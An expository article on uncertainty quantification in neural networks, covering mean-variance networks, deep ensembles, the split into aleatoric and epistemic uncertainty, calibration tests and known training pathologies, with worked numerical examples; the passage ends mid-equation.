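# Ensemble disagreement and mean-variance networks as estimates of epistemic and aleatoric uncertainty

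## The two kinds of uncertainty and how the two estimates are computed

A neural network trained for regression, the prediction of a number from some inputs, normally returns one value and no indication of how far off it may be. A common remedy is to train several networks on the same task and have each return a variance along with its prediction. Users take the average of the variances as an estimate of how noisy the outcome is, and the disagreement among the predictions as an estimate of how poorly the networks have learned the underlying relation.

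Suppose a model predicts a household's electricity use on a winter evening from the outdoor temperature. Two evenings at 5 °C will have different meter readings if, for example, the household has guests and the oven on during one of them. Even someone who knew the exact average use at 5 °C would therefore make some error. This is aleatoric uncertainty, which comes from randomness in the outcome and remains even when the true relation between input and outcome is known. The model may also have the average wrong. If the records contain hardly any evenings below −10 °C, many different curves fit them about equally well but predict different usage in a hard frost. This is epistemic uncertainty, which comes from not knowing the true relation. Records of more cold evenings would reduce the epistemic uncertainty but not the aleatoric uncertainty.

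*Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty in Machine Learning* (Hüllermeier and Waegeman, 2019) distinguishes the two kinds of uncertainty by whether more information can reduce them. Uncertainty about how a tossed coin will land is aleatoric, because no further information would settle it. Someone who knows no Swahili may be just as unsure whether "kichwa" means head or tail, but that uncertainty is epistemic, because a dictionary would resolve it. The paper also counts two failures as epistemic: the chosen type of model may be unable to represent the right function, or training may have picked the wrong function from those the model can represent.

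The split between aleatoric and epistemic uncertainty depends on the model's inputs. Adding the number of people at home as an input, for example, makes part of what looked like noise predictable. For this reason, Gillis and Trappenberg (2026), in *Uncertainty quantification for trustworthy deep learning*, describe the split as a modelling convention, not a property of the data. Any estimate of aleatoric uncertainty is therefore relative to a fixed list of inputs.

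In symbols, write the outcome as a true function plus noise, $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$, and the model's prediction as $\hat f(x)$. The prediction error then has two parts:

$$y - \hat f(x) = \varepsilon + \big(f(x) - \hat f(x)\big).$$

*Practical Confidence and Prediction Intervals*, an early treatment of the problem for neural networks, uses this equation to construct two kinds of interval. A confidence interval should contain $f(x)$, and a prediction interval should contain $y$, so the prediction interval is always wider. An electricity supplier wants the prediction interval, while a physicist looking for the law behind noisy readings wants the confidence interval, which requires estimating the epistemic part on its own.

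### A network with two outputs

A mean-variance network outputs a mean $\mu(x)$ and a variance $\sigma^2(x)$ for each input. In *Learning Local Error Bars for Nonlinear Regression*, Nix and Weigend (1994) built one by adding an auxiliary output to an ordinary regression network. The new output had its own hidden layer, which received both the raw input and the features the network had formed while learning the mean. They passed this output through an exponential to keep the variance positive. In *What Uncertainties Do We Need in Bayesian Deep Learning for Computer Vision?*, Kendall and Gal (2017) do nearly the same. Their network outputs the logarithm of the variance, which can take any value and avoids a possible division by zero in the loss.

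No data set lists the correct variance for each input, so the variance output has no target of its own. The way round this is to treat each observed outcome as a draw from a normal distribution with the network's mean and variance, and to penalise the network when that distribution gives the outcome a low probability. The resulting loss is the Gaussian negative log-likelihood:

$$L = \frac{\log \sigma^2(x)}{2} + \frac{(y-\mu(x))^2}{2\sigma^2(x)} + \text{constant}.$$

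Increasing the variance raises the logarithm term and lowers the squared-error term. If the prediction misses by 1, a variance of 1 gives a loss of 0.50 (leaving out the constant). A variance of 0.25 gives 1.31 because the squared-error term is larger, and a variance of 4 gives 0.82 because the logarithm is larger. Setting the derivative with respect to $\sigma^2$ to zero shows that the best variance for a single point is its squared error, and for many outcomes near the same input it is their average squared error. The network can therefore learn heteroscedastic noise, which varies in size with the input, without noise labels.

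However, that average uses distances from the network's predicted mean, not the true mean. Nix and Weigend already noted that their error bars include misfit as well as noise. In a nearly noiseless synthetic test in *Position* (2025), a critique of epistemic uncertainty estimates, bias in the mean inflated the aleatoric estimate.

The variance output also affects how the network fits the mean, because the gradient of the loss with respect to $\mu$ contains a factor $1/\sigma^2$ that concentrates training on regions where the variance output is small. Nix and Weigend consider this a benefit once the variances are roughly right, since outliers from noisy regions then have less influence on the fit. Early in training, however, the network assigns a high variance to points it happens to fit badly, so they get little weight and stay badly fitted. To prevent this, Nix and Weigend trained in three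 phases. They first fitted the mean on one half of the data with squared error, then froze it and fitted the variance on the other half, and finally reshuffled the data and trained everything together. They used the other half in the second phase because errors on points the network has already fitted may be too small to give the right variance.

### Five networks instead of one

A single mean-variance network gives no estimate of epistemic uncertainty. Lakshminarayanan, Pritzel and Blundell (2016), in *Simple and Scalable Predictive Uncertainty Estimation using Deep Ensembles*, proposed to get one by training several. Their recipe is short:

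1. Give each network a mean output and a variance output. They keep the variance positive with the softplus function, $\log(1+e^z)$, plus a small floor such as $10^{-6}$.
2. Train each network on the entire training set with the negative log-likelihood, starting from its own random weights and taking the data in its own random order. Five networks are the recommended default.
3. Average the five predicted distributions with equal weight, and approximate the resulting mixture by one normal distribution with the same mean and variance.

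Such a group is called a deep ensemble, and each network is a member. An older practice in statistics is to train each member on a different random resample of the data. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues found that this made results worse, and noted that a resample contains only about 63% of the distinct data points. Their method also included an optional step, training on slightly perturbed inputs, which did not help significantly on the regression benchmarks.

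The usual shortcut at the time was to train several networks on plain squared error and use the spread of their predictions as the variance. Lakshminarayanan and colleagues compared this shortcut with learned variances on standard regression data sets. Some of the resulting negative log-likelihoods on held-out data (lower is better):

| Data set | Five squared-error networks, variance from their spread | One mean-variance network | Five mean-variance networks |
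|---|---|---|---|
| Boston housing | 17.28 | 2.55 | 2.41 |
| Concrete strength | 16.07 | 3.22 | 3.06 |
| Energy efficiency | 9.54 | 1.61 | 1.38 |
| Robot arm (Kin8nm) | 2.12 | −1.11 | −1.20 |
| Naval propulsion | −5.68 | −5.65 | −5.63 |
| Power plant | 35.78 | 2.82 | 2.79 |
| Protein structure | 40.98 | 2.87 | 2.83 |

Even a single network with a learned variance beats the shortcut by a wide margin on every data set except naval propulsion, where all three methods perform equally well. The squared-error ensembles do worse because their intervals are far too narrow. Their predictions were as accurate as those of the mean-variance ensembles, or slightly more accurate, on all seven data sets. On a larger data set, where the task is to predict a song's release year, their 80% intervals contained only 20% of outcomes.

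This is strong evidence that a predictive distribution needs a noise term, but it is weaker evidence about the spread than it may seem. The spread of squared-error networks contains no noise term, so it will be too small when scored against noisy outcomes, even if it tracks the error in the function well. Going from one mean-variance network to five brought modest gains here, on test points from the same source as the training data. In a toy problem with 20 noisy points from the curve $y = x^3$, the ensemble helped most far from those points, where an epistemic estimate should rise.

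### Splitting the variance

To see where the two estimates come from, pick one of the $M$ members at random and draw an outcome from its normal distribution. If the draw comes from member $m$, the expected square of the outcome is $\sigma_m^2 + \mu_m^2$. Averaging over members and subtracting the square of the overall mean $\mu_* = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m \mu_m$ gives the variance of the mixture:

$$\sigma_*^2 = \frac{1}{M}\sum_m\left(\sigma_m^2+\mu_m^2\right)-\mu_*^2 = \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2}_{\text{average of the variances}} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{M}\sum_m (\mu_m-\mu_*)^2}_{\text{variance of the means}}.$$

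This is the law of total variance. Depeweg, Hernández-Lobato and colleagues (2017), in *Decomposition of Uncertainty in Bayesian Deep Learning for Efficient and Risk-sensitive Learning*, apply it to Bayesian neural networks, which use a probability distribution over weights instead of an ensemble's handful of trained copies. They label the average variance aleatoric and the variance of the means epistemic. Kendall and Gal use the same sum, but get their different predictions by running one network many times with random weights masked out. For a deep ensemble, the variance of the means is the ensemble spread.

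Take five members that predict the household's use on one evening, in kilowatt-hours:

| Member | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 | 2.1 | 2.1 |
| Variance | 0.25 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.25 |
| Squared distance of the mean from 2.1 | 0.01 | 0.09 | 0.09 | 0.01 | 0.00 | 0.04 |

The aleatoric estimate is 0.25, the epistemic estimate 0.04 and the total 0.29. The total corresponds to a standard deviation of about 0.54 and a 95% prediction interval from roughly 1.0 to 3.2 kilowatt-hours. By these estimates, 86% of the variance is noise, and more data would narrow the interval only a little. With so few members, the epistemic estimate is sensitive to the choice of divisor. Dividing by $M-1$ instead of $M$, as is usual for a sample variance, would raise it by a quarter, to 0.05.

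The equation holds for any five means and variances, even if all of them are wrong, so it cannot show that the labels "epistemic" and "aleatoric" are accurate. Adding 1 kilowatt-hour to every mean, for example, changes all five predictions but leaves the spread at 0.04. *A High- and Variable-Dimensional Measurement of the Z+jets Differential Cross Section* (2026), a particle-physics paper, describes the variance over an ensemble as the simplest epistemic estimate and warns that it does not reveal a limitation common to all members.

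The split is useful where the labels do fit. Depeweg and colleagues had a Bayesian neural network choose which data to collect next in three small simulated problems, using either the epistemic part or total uncertainty as the guide. After 150 rounds, the epistemic part gave better test log-likelihoods (higher is better) on a problem with heteroscedastic noise, −1.79 against −1.92, and on a simulated control task, 1.18 against 0.57. On the remaining problem the results were almost the same, because both quantities were high in the same places.

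For classification, the decomposition uses entropy instead of variance. Entropy measures how evenly a distribution spreads probability over the possible outcomes. The entropy of the members' averaged probabilities is the total uncertainty, the average of the members' entropies is the aleatoric part, and the difference is the epistemic part. Depeweg and colleagues identify that difference as the mutual information between the outcome and the weights, or how much learning the outcome would reveal about which weights are right. *Provable Uncertainty Decomposition via Higher-Order Calibration* (Ahdritz, Gollakota and colleagues, 2024) illustrates the split with a model that gives an X-ray a 50% chance of showing a bone that needs a cast. If every member predicts 50%, the total uncertainty is one bit, all of it aleatoric. If half the members predict 0% and half predict 100%, the total is still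 one bit, but all of it is epistemic.

### Ranking errors and getting their size right

A user may want an uncertainty estimate to be larger where errors are larger, or to match the size of the errors. An estimate can do one without the other. If it is ten times too large for every input, it can still rank all the predictions correctly. An estimate that is the same for every input can have the right size on average, but it can't rank the predictions.

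Rank correlation tests whether the uncertainties put the predictions in the same order as the errors do. *Uncertainty Quantification and Propagation in Atomistic Machine Learning* (2024) describes the usual version, Spearman's, which replaces the uncertainties and the errors by their ranks and computes the correlation between the ranks. It runs from −1 to 1, with 0 for no relation. Rescaling the uncertainties leaves it unchanged, as *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* (2026) points out, so it gives no information about their size. The order is enough for some purposes. *Single-model uncertainty quantification in neural network potentials* (2023), which concerns learned models of the forces between atoms, relies on rank correlation because its aim is to find the configurations where the model errs most and add them to the training data.

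Even a perfect uncertainty estimate will not reach a correlation of 1 with the absolute errors, because each error is a single random draw. In a simulation where Nix and Weigend set the noise themselves, their predicted standard deviations had an ordinary correlation of 0.55 with the absolute errors on new data, while the true standard deviations had a correlation of only 0.58. *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) advises against Spearman's coefficient, reporting that it was unstable on small test sets and fell towards zero as test sets grew. That fall is unlikely to be general, since a sample correlation should settle at the population value. The paper instead recommends measuring how fast the remaining error falls as the most uncertain predictions are discarded step by step.

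The standard test of the size of an uncertainty estimate is coverage, the share of outcomes that fall inside a stated interval. Yang and Yee (2023), in *Towards Reliable Uncertainty Quantification via Deep Ensemble in Multi-output Regression Task*, explain it with ten test points and a 60% interval. Six points should fall inside the interval. If eight do, the model is underconfident, and if four do, it is overconfident. Calibration is this kind of agreement between stated uncertainty and observed error frequencies. In the same simulation by Nix and Weigend, 67.0% of errors fell within one predicted standard deviation and 94.6% within two, close to the 68.3% and 95.4% of a normal distribution. On new points from measured laser data, the shares were 63.1% and 88.0%, so the error bars were somewhat too short.

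Intervals can have roughly the right coverage on average and still be wrong for particular inputs. *How to Evaluate Uncertainty Estimates in Machine Learning for Regression?* (Sluijterman, Cator and Heskes, 2021) gives an example in which the noise varies with the input but the intervals all have the same width. The 68% intervals contained 65% of the points, although they were too wide in some places and too narrow in others. Hüllermeier and Waegeman make the same distinction with a patient, who wants to know how reliable a test is in her own case and learns little from its average reliability. A partial remedy is to sort predictions into bins by stated uncertainty and compare the average predicted variance with the average squared error in each bin, as *Multi-Fidelity Training Reshapes Uncertainty Decomposition in Atomistic Models* does with 15 bins.

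The negative log-likelihood on held-out data is attractive because it depends on both the order and the size of the uncertainties. However, it also depends on the accuracy of the predictions. Sluijterman and colleagues cite a well-known method that matched or beat its rivals on likelihood in all ten benchmark data sets, but also had lower prediction error in nine of them. We can't tell from the likelihoods alone whether its uncertainties were any better.

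### What ordinary data cannot settle

All of these tests compare a prediction with an observed outcome, which combines the noise with the error in the function. The five members above had 0.25 of noise and 0.04 of spread. A second ensemble with the same mean of 2.1, but 0.10 of noise and 0.19 of spread, has the same total of 0.29 and so the same normal distribution for the outcome. The two would have identical coverage and likelihood on any test set, yet the first implies that more data would hardly help and the second that it would help a great deal. Sluijterman and colleagues note more generally that one method can outscore another even with a worse epistemic estimate, because a better aleatoric estimate makes up for it.

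Ahdritz and colleagues show that the obstacle is the data rather than the choice of score. Suppose a model gives a 50% prediction to a large set of X-rays that it cannot tell apart. The X-rays may all be ambiguous, or half may be clear cases for a cast and half clear cases against. With one label per image, both situations produce the same even mix of labels. A second, independent label from another doctor distinguishes them, because the two labels always match on clear cases but differ half the time on ambiguous ones. Similarly, in regression, half the squared difference between two independent outcomes at the same input equals the noise variance on average, whatever the true function is. But most data sets contain one outcome per input, and some could never contain more, since a patient's illness runs its course only once.

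Repeated outcomes help check the noise estimate, but the epistemic estimate is harder to check, and knowing the true function would still not be enough. Sluijterman and colleagues illustrate this with a straight line through the origin whose slope is unknown, and a flawless procedure for computing 95% confidence intervals on the slope. If the interval from one training set contains the true slope, the true line lies inside the resulting band at every input. If it doesn't, the line lies outside the band everywhere except at the origin. Measured coverage of the function is therefore 100% or 0%, not 95%, even though the procedure is correct. In more flexible models, the errors at different inputs are less closely tied, but they still come from the same fitted weights. Checking the 95% coverage requires drawing many training sets from the same source and refitting the model to each. Sluijterman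 and colleagues therefore propose testing on simulated data, where the experimenter has specified both the function and the noise.

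## Theory: what a network's variance output learns

Because a mean-variance network's variance output has no target of its own, what it learns depends on the loss. Write $r = y - \mu(x)$ for the residual, the gap between an outcome and the predicted mean. For one data point, the gradients of the Gaussian negative log-likelihood are

$$\frac{\partial L}{\partial \mu} = -\frac{r}{\sigma^2}, \qquad \frac{\partial L}{\partial \sigma^2} = \frac{\sigma^2 - r^2}{2\sigma^4}.$$

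Training moves each output in the direction that lowers the loss, so the mean moves towards the outcome, and it moves less when the variance output is large. The variance output moves towards the squared residual. The true noise affects training only through the residuals, which also contain any error in the mean.

### Misfit counted as noise

Hold the mean output at some input fixed, and suppose that many new outcomes $y = f(x) + \varepsilon$ arrive there, where the noise $\varepsilon$ averages zero and has variance $s^2(x)$. Each residual is then $\varepsilon + (f(x) - \mu(x))$. Squaring it and taking the average gives

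$$\mathbb{E}[r^2] = \mathbb{E}[\varepsilon^2] + 2\big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)\,\mathbb{E}[\varepsilon] + \big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2 = s^2(x) + \big(f(x)-\mu(x)\big)^2.$$

The middle term of the expanded squared residual vanishes because the noise averages zero. The best variance output is the average squared residual, so it equals the true noise variance plus the squared error of the predicted mean. If the noise variance is 0.25 and the predicted mean is off by 0.5, the best variance output is 0.50, and half of it comes from the error in the mean.

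*One step closer to unbiased aleatoric uncertainty estimation* (2023) also decomposes the variance output into the noise and the squared error of the prediction. *Position* cites that paper for its own version of the decomposition, but the formula in its main text has the observed outcome $y$ where the true mean $f(x)$ belongs. Read literally, the formula would count the noise twice and give $2s^2(x)$ even when the predicted mean is exact. The appendix has the correct form and notes that it still holds if the mean is fitted first, as Nix and Weigend did. Such a change to training improves the noise estimate only if it makes the predicted mean more accurate.

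For a prediction interval, none of this is a defect. The best variance output is exactly the expected squared error on a new outcome, which is what the interval should reflect. The trouble starts when someone reads it as aleatoric uncertainty, or adds the ensemble spread to it. If every member's variance output is at its best value, their average is

$$\frac{1}{M}\sum_m \sigma_m^2 = s^2 + (f-\mu_*)^2 + \frac{1}{M}\sum_m(\mu_m-\mu_*)^2.$$

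The average of the networks' predicted variances is meant to estimate aleatoric uncertainty, but it also includes the ensemble spread and the squared error of the averaged prediction $\mu_*$. If the noise variance is 0.12, the averaged prediction is off by 0.3, and the spread is 0.04, the average variance is 0.12 + 0.09 + 0.04 = 0.25, about twice the noise. Adding the spread again gives a total of 0.29, while the expected squared error of the ensemble's prediction is 0.12 + 0.09 = 0.21.

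*Beyond Homoscedasticity* (Zhou, Li et al., 2026) illustrates the effect of scarce data with a model that estimates people's ages from photographs. The model might predict a standard deviation of 2 years for a clear photograph of a 35-year-old and 5 years for a blurred one. For a photograph of an 80-year-old as clear as the first, it might predict 10 years, because the training data contain few people of that age. Training on more photographs of old people would reduce that standard deviation, so much of the uncertainty is epistemic, even though it appears in the variance output.

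### Why badly fitted regions stay badly fitted

The gradient for the mean is divided by $\sigma^2$, which makes it harder for further training to reduce the misfit. If two points have the same residual but variance outputs of 1 and 100, their weights in that gradient are 1 and 0.01. *On the Pitfalls of Heteroscedastic Uncertainty Estimation with Probabilistic Neural Networks* (Seitzer, Tavakoli and colleagues, 2022) shows that this is equivalent to training the mean with squared error on data resampled so that each point appears with frequency proportional to $1/\sigma^2$.

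The weighting reinforces itself because the variance output follows the squared residual. Once $\sigma^2$ matches $r^2$, the pull $r/\sigma^2$ becomes $1/r$. The pull is then 10 for a point with a residual of 0.1, and 0.1 for a point with a residual of 10. Under squared error the pull equals the residual, so these values would be swapped.

Seitzer and colleagues demonstrate the problem on an easy function, $y = 0.4\sin(2\pi x)$ with a noise standard deviation of 0.01. A network trained on squared error reached the best possible fit in about 100,000 updates, but a mean-variance network still had part of the curve wrong after 10 million updates. It first learned roughly the best straight line, with a variance that matched the distances from the line to the curve. That state is fairly stable because the errors above and below the line balance. The network then began to fit the curve from the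 left, where its variance output fell. The points it had not yet fitted lost weight in training until each counted as if it were sampled with probability about $10^{-5}$ instead of the uniform $10^{-3}$.

The true mean still minimises the loss in this example, so the fault is in the optimisation rather than the objective. As Nix and Weigend argued, the weighting helps when the variance output measures noise, but the gradient is the same when a large variance comes from misfit. Seitzer and colleagues found that likelihood training on a physical dynamics data set had effectively ignored some points by giving them high variances. Those points recorded the physical interactions that mattered most for the task. Zhou and colleagues expect the problem to affect rare cases most in general, because they tend to have the largest residuals and so get the weakest correction.

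Researchers disagree about how often this happens in practice. In *Deep Heteroskedastic Regression*, Jordahn, Harrison and colleagues (2026) generally did not see the problem in experiments on several kinds of data and architecture. Many existing methods predicted the mean well if training continued until the mean had converged. The sinusoid shows that the failure can be severe and can outlast any reasonable training time, but not that it is typical. Seitzer and colleagues propose a fix, β-NLL, which weakens the division by the variance.

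### Noise fitted as signal

The formula for the best variance assumed that the mean output did not depend on the labels used to estimate the variance. Training breaks this assumption because the network fits both outputs to the same labels. In the extreme case, the mean passes through every training label, so $\mu(x) = y$ and every residual is zero. The mean then includes the noise, and its error $f(x) - \mu(x)$ is exactly $-\varepsilon$.

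When the residual is zero, the gradient of the loss with respect to the variance is $1/(2\sigma^2)$. This is positive for any variance, so training keeps pushing the variance output down. Leaving out the constant, the loss at such a point is −2.3 for a variance of 0.01, −4.6 for 0.0001 and −6.9 for 0.000001, and it has no lower limit. Wong-Toi, Boyd and colleagues (2025) point out in *On the Effect of Regularization on Nonparametric Mean-Variance Regression* that a single interpolated point is enough to make the whole objective unbounded. The small floor that Lakshminarayanan and colleagues put under the variance keeps the loss finite, but the variance output at an interpolated point then falls toward that floor, whose value is unrelated to the noise.

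Jordahn and colleagues observed this collapse when they trained large networks without held-out data. The variance outputs shrank to nearly zero, and the uncertainty estimates on test data were extremely poor. They fix this by fitting the variance on data that was not used to fit the mean, as Nix and Weigend did with the other half of their training set. The earlier derivation then applies again, so the variance output learns the noise plus the squared error of the mean. That error now includes the error caused by fitting the mean to noise in its training data.

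Between no overfitting and full interpolation, the loss of variance depends on how many labels constrain the mean. Suppose there are $n$ labels at one input and the network can choose its mean there freely. The likelihood is highest when the mean output equals the average label $\bar y$ and the variance output equals the average squared distance from $\bar y$. The labels lie closer to their own average than to the true mean, by an amount that follows from the identity

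$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - f)^2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_i (y_i - \bar y)^2 + (\bar y - f)^2.$$

On average, the left side is $s^2$. The last term is the squared error of an average of $n$ labels, which is $s^2/n$ on average. That leaves an expected variance output of

$$s^2 - \frac{s^2}{n} = \frac{n-1}{n}\,s^2.$$

The following table gives the consequences as multiples of the true noise variance:

| Labels at the input | 1 | 2 | 5 | 10 | 100 |
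|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expected variance output | 0 | 0.50 | 0.80 | 0.90 | 0.99 |
| Expected squared error of the mean | 1 | 0.50 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| Expected squared error on a new outcome | 2 | 1.50 | 1.20 | 1.10 | 1.01 |

With two labels, the network's variance output is half the noise variance, while its squared error on new outcomes is one and a half times the noise variance, so the output is too small by a factor of three. With ten labels the factor is about 1.2, and with a hundred the difference hardly matters.

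In a real network, labels at neighbouring inputs also help estimate the mean at each input, because the network does not choose each mean separately. Linear regression with constant noise has a similar correction. With $p$ coefficients and $N$ data points, the expected maximum-likelihood variance is $(N-p)/N$ times the true variance. A modern network often has far more parameters than data points, and the likelihood then does not prevent the variance estimate from reaching zero.

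### One label per input

Underfitting makes the variance output too large, and overfitting makes it too small. Telling which has happened requires knowing how much of the variation in the labels is noise, and the data alone do not determine this when each input has only one label.

Suppose electricity use on four evenings at 5.0, 5.1, 5.2 and 5.3 °C is recorded as 2.0, 2.7, 1.6 and 2.5 kilowatt-hours. These records could come from a flat average of 2.2 with a noise variance of about 0.19, or from an average that jumps up and down with every tenth of a degree and no noise at all. More evenings would not settle the matter if each had a slightly different temperature, because a sufficiently jagged function can pass through those points too. Statisticians call it an identification problem when different explanations imply the same observations, so that no number of such observations can show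 which is right.

Nobody would believe the jagged account of electricity use, but the reason is prior knowledge about heating, not anything in the four numbers. That knowledge allows neighbouring evenings to stand in for repeated measurements. If two neighbouring inputs $x$ and $x'$ have the same noise variance, half the squared difference between their outcomes is on average

$$\mathbb{E}\!\left[\frac{(y-y')^2}{2}\right] = s^2 + \frac{\big(f(x)-f(x')\big)^2}{2}.$$

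If average use changes by at most 0.1 between neighbours, this estimate of the noise is too high by at most 0.005. Without a limit like this, the second term could account for the whole difference.

More data does not correct a wrong assumption about smoothness. In *Experts Don't Cheat*, Johnson, Tarlow and colleagues (2024) trained several models on yes-or-no labels whose true probability varied slowly in some places and rapidly in others. A large training set made both an ensemble and a Gaussian process (a model with an explicit assumption about smoothness) more certain of a function that was too smooth, and they gave low uncertainty estimates in a region where they had failed to fit the rapid variation.

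### Regularisation decides between signal and noise

A neural network's smoothness assumption comes mainly from its architecture and from regularisation, which means any pressure during training towards simpler functions. Wong-Toi and colleagues developed a theory of how regularisation divides the variation in the labels between mean and variance. It concerns overparameterised networks, those with many more parameters than data points, and it uses separate networks for the mean and for the precision $\Lambda(x) = 1/\sigma^2(x)$. The training objective is

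$$\rho \cdot \text{likelihood loss} + (1-\rho)\big[\gamma \cdot \text{penalty on the mean} + (1-\gamma)\cdot\text{penalty on the precision}\big],$$

where each penalty is the sum of the squared weights of that network. The setting $\rho$, between 0 and 1, controls how much fitting the data matters relative to simplicity. The setting $\gamma$, also between 0 and 1, divides the pressure for simplicity between the two networks.

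As $\rho$ and $\gamma$ vary, the trained networks fall into a few distinct patterns, which Wong-Toi and colleagues call phases by analogy with ice and water:

| Regularisation | Mean output | Variance output |
|---|---|---|
| Strong overall | Nearly constant | Nearly constant |
| Moderate, mostly on the mean | Too flat to follow the data | Accounts for the remaining variation as noise |
| Very little on the mean | Passes almost through every label | Carries almost no information |
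| Very little on the precision | Leaves residuals | Spiky, copying individual residuals |
| Balanced, in a fairly narrow range | Follows the main structure | Follows the size of the noise |

Some of the boundaries are sharp, so a small change in a penalty can switch a network from treating nearly everything as signal to treating nearly everything as noise. Repeated runs with the same settings can also reach noticeably different solutions.

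To find out whether these patterns depend on the particular network, Wong-Toi and colleagues replaced the networks with arbitrary smooth functions and penalised their average squared slope instead of their weights. The approach comes from field theory in physics, which finds the shape of a whole function by minimising an energy. For one input variable with evenly spread data, their objective leads to two conditions at any smooth solution:

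$$\Lambda\,(\mu - y) = a\,\mu'', \qquad \frac{(y-\mu)^2 - 1/\Lambda}{2} = b\,\Lambda''.$$

Here $a = 2(1-\rho)\gamma/\rho$ and $b = 2(1-\rho)(1-\gamma)/\rho$ are the strengths of the two smoothness penalties, and double primes denote second derivatives. The first condition balances fitting the mean to the labels against keeping it smooth. The labels affect the mean less where the precision is low, because of the same $1/\sigma^2$ weighting as before. In the second condition, each variance equals its own squared residual when $b = 0$, and a positive $b$ smooths the variance across neighbouring inputs.

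The solutions in this theory are flat at the edges of the input range, so averaging the second condition over the whole range makes its right-hand side zero. The average variance therefore equals the average squared residual on the training labels, whatever the value of $b$. A penalty on the precision can move variance from one input to another, but it can't make the average variance include noise that the mean has already fitted.

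Wong-Toi and colleagues prove that the conditions have no solution without regularisation, and that the objective has no lower bound if only one of the two functions is penalised. They conclude that both need a penalty. Their proof that a solution exists also assumes an upper bound on the precision, which is equivalent to a positive lower bound on the variance. In their setting, a mean curve that follows every label has a finite penalty, and a constant precision has zero penalty. Without the bound, shrinking that constant variance would lower the loss indefinitely, even with both penalties.

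Numerical solutions of the theory show the same patterns as trained networks, which suggests that the patterns come from the objective rather than from a particular architecture. Wong-Toi and colleagues did not derive where the boundaries lie, so the theory explains why a balanced range exists but can't predict where it is for a new data set. Users still have to search for it, although the theory suggests that searching along one dimension is enough.

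The theory also predicts that the effective strength of the smoothing is inversely proportional to the density of the data, so the same penalty flattens the mean more where data are sparse. If the true function has structure there, the mean will miss it, and the missed structure will enter the residuals as apparent noise. With very weak regularisation, however, the mean can pass through the few labels in the region, and the variance output falls towards zero. Sparsity alone therefore does not determine whether the variance output is too high or too low.

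### Two labels per input

Repeated labels remove the need for a smoothness assumption. Suppose there are two independent outcomes, $y_1$ and $y_2$, at each input, and that neither had any part in fitting the mean. Half their squared difference gives the noise, and the product of their residuals gives the squared error of the mean:

$$\mathbb{E}\big[(y_1-\mu)(y_2-\mu)\big] = (f-\mu)^2.$$

The two residuals have the same misfit but independent noise, so the noise averages out of their product. If the noise variance is 0.12 and the mean is off by 0.3, the squared residual averages 0.21, half the squared difference averages 0.12, and the product averages 0.09. According to Johnson and colleagues, Lahlou and colleagues (2021) trained a model to predict the squared difference between two outcomes and used its predictions to estimate both kinds of uncertainty in regression.

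Johnson and colleagues extend the idea to classification. They train a model to predict two independent labels for the same input, and the model is given the first label before it predicts the second. The first label doesn't help a model that has already learned the true probabilities, so if it changes the second prediction, the model was missing something about the input. They call this use of the first label cheating.

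Suppose a model predicts a 50% chance of heads for a group of coins that it cannot tell apart. If all the coins are fair, seeing one head leaves the chance of another at 50%. But suppose half the coins land heads 90% of the time and half 10% of the time. The chance of two heads is then (0.81 + 0.01)/2 = 0.41, so after one head the chance of another is 0.41/0.5 = 82%. Johnson and colleagues compute the epistemic variance as the first probability times the increase:

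$$0.5 \times (0.82 - 0.5) = 0.16.$$

This variance is the square of 0.4, the distance between the prediction and either true probability. They prove that, in general, if the model's predictions of pairs are calibrated, this variance equals the average squared gap between predicted and true probability over inputs that the model treats alike. The proof does not require the model to fit the data well, so the estimate includes misfit that every member of an ensemble might share.

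Ahdritz and colleagues prove a matching guarantee for aleatoric uncertainty. It applies to models that predict a mixture of probabilities, such as "half of these coins are at 90% and half at 10%". Such a model is higher-order calibrated if each mixture it predicts is the true one for the inputs that receive that prediction. Its aleatoric estimate then equals the average true aleatoric uncertainty of those inputs. If noise is measured as $p(1-p)$, the coins have an aleatoric uncertainty of 0.09 and an epistemic uncertainty of 0.16, for a total of 0.25.

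Two labels per input are enough for that measure of noise, because it depends only on the averages of $p$ and $p^2$, and the average of $p^2$ can be estimated from how often the two labels match. Recovering the full mixture takes more labels, and the bound on the remaining error shrinks only as the inverse square root of the number of labels per input. For outcomes with two categories, the bound is still 0.1 with 100 labels per input.

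Ahdritz and colleagues also give a procedure that doesn't require repeated labels for the whole training set. It takes a trained model, groups inputs by the model's prediction, and collects repeated labels within each group. By their bound, about 1,000 inputs per group, each labelled twice, are enough to estimate the distribution of label pairs to within 0.1 with 95% confidence, again for two categories.

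Both guarantees hold only on average over inputs that the model does not distinguish. The coin model can learn that its estimate of 0.5 is typically off by 0.4, but not whether it is too high or too low for a particular coin. Both proofs also cover only categorical outcomes and assume calibration, which a trained model may lack. In a language task about the digits of π, Johnson and colleagues found confidence values above 1, which a calibrated model could not produce.

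For yes-or-no outcomes, they also provide a bound that doesn't require the model to be calibrated. It uses held-out inputs with two labels each, multiplies the two residuals for each input, and compares the products with the model's estimated variances to get a factor for rescaling those variances. After rescaling, the true probability lies within about 4.5 standard deviations of the prediction for at least 95% of inputs, provided that the held-out sample was not unlucky. A normal distribution would need only about 2 standard deviations, so avoiding assumptions more than doubles the interval's width.

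Johnson and colleagues tested the pair method on small photographs, each labelled by more than 50 people, so that the share of people choosing each label was close to the true probability. They compared each method's average epistemic variance with its actual squared error, both summed over the ten categories. An ensemble of eight networks had a variance of 0.014 and a squared error of 0.053. A pair-trained network of the same kind had a variance of 0.052 and a squared error of 0.068, and one with a different architecture had a variance of 0.054 and a squared error of 0.052. The researchers then made the task harder by scrambling the middle of each image and adding categories. The ensemble's squared error rose to 0.148, but its variance stayed at 0.014. The better of the two pair-trained models had a variance of 0.153 and a squared error of 0.150.

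## Theory: what the spread of an ensemble measures

The spread in Johnson and colleagues' test could stay the same while the error grew because spread contains only part of each member's error.

### Three parts of a member's error

Imagine repeating the whole exercise many times, each time drawing a new training set of the same size and training new networks on it from new random seeds. At a fixed input, the error of member $m$ can then be written as

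$$\mu_m - f = b + c + d_m.$$

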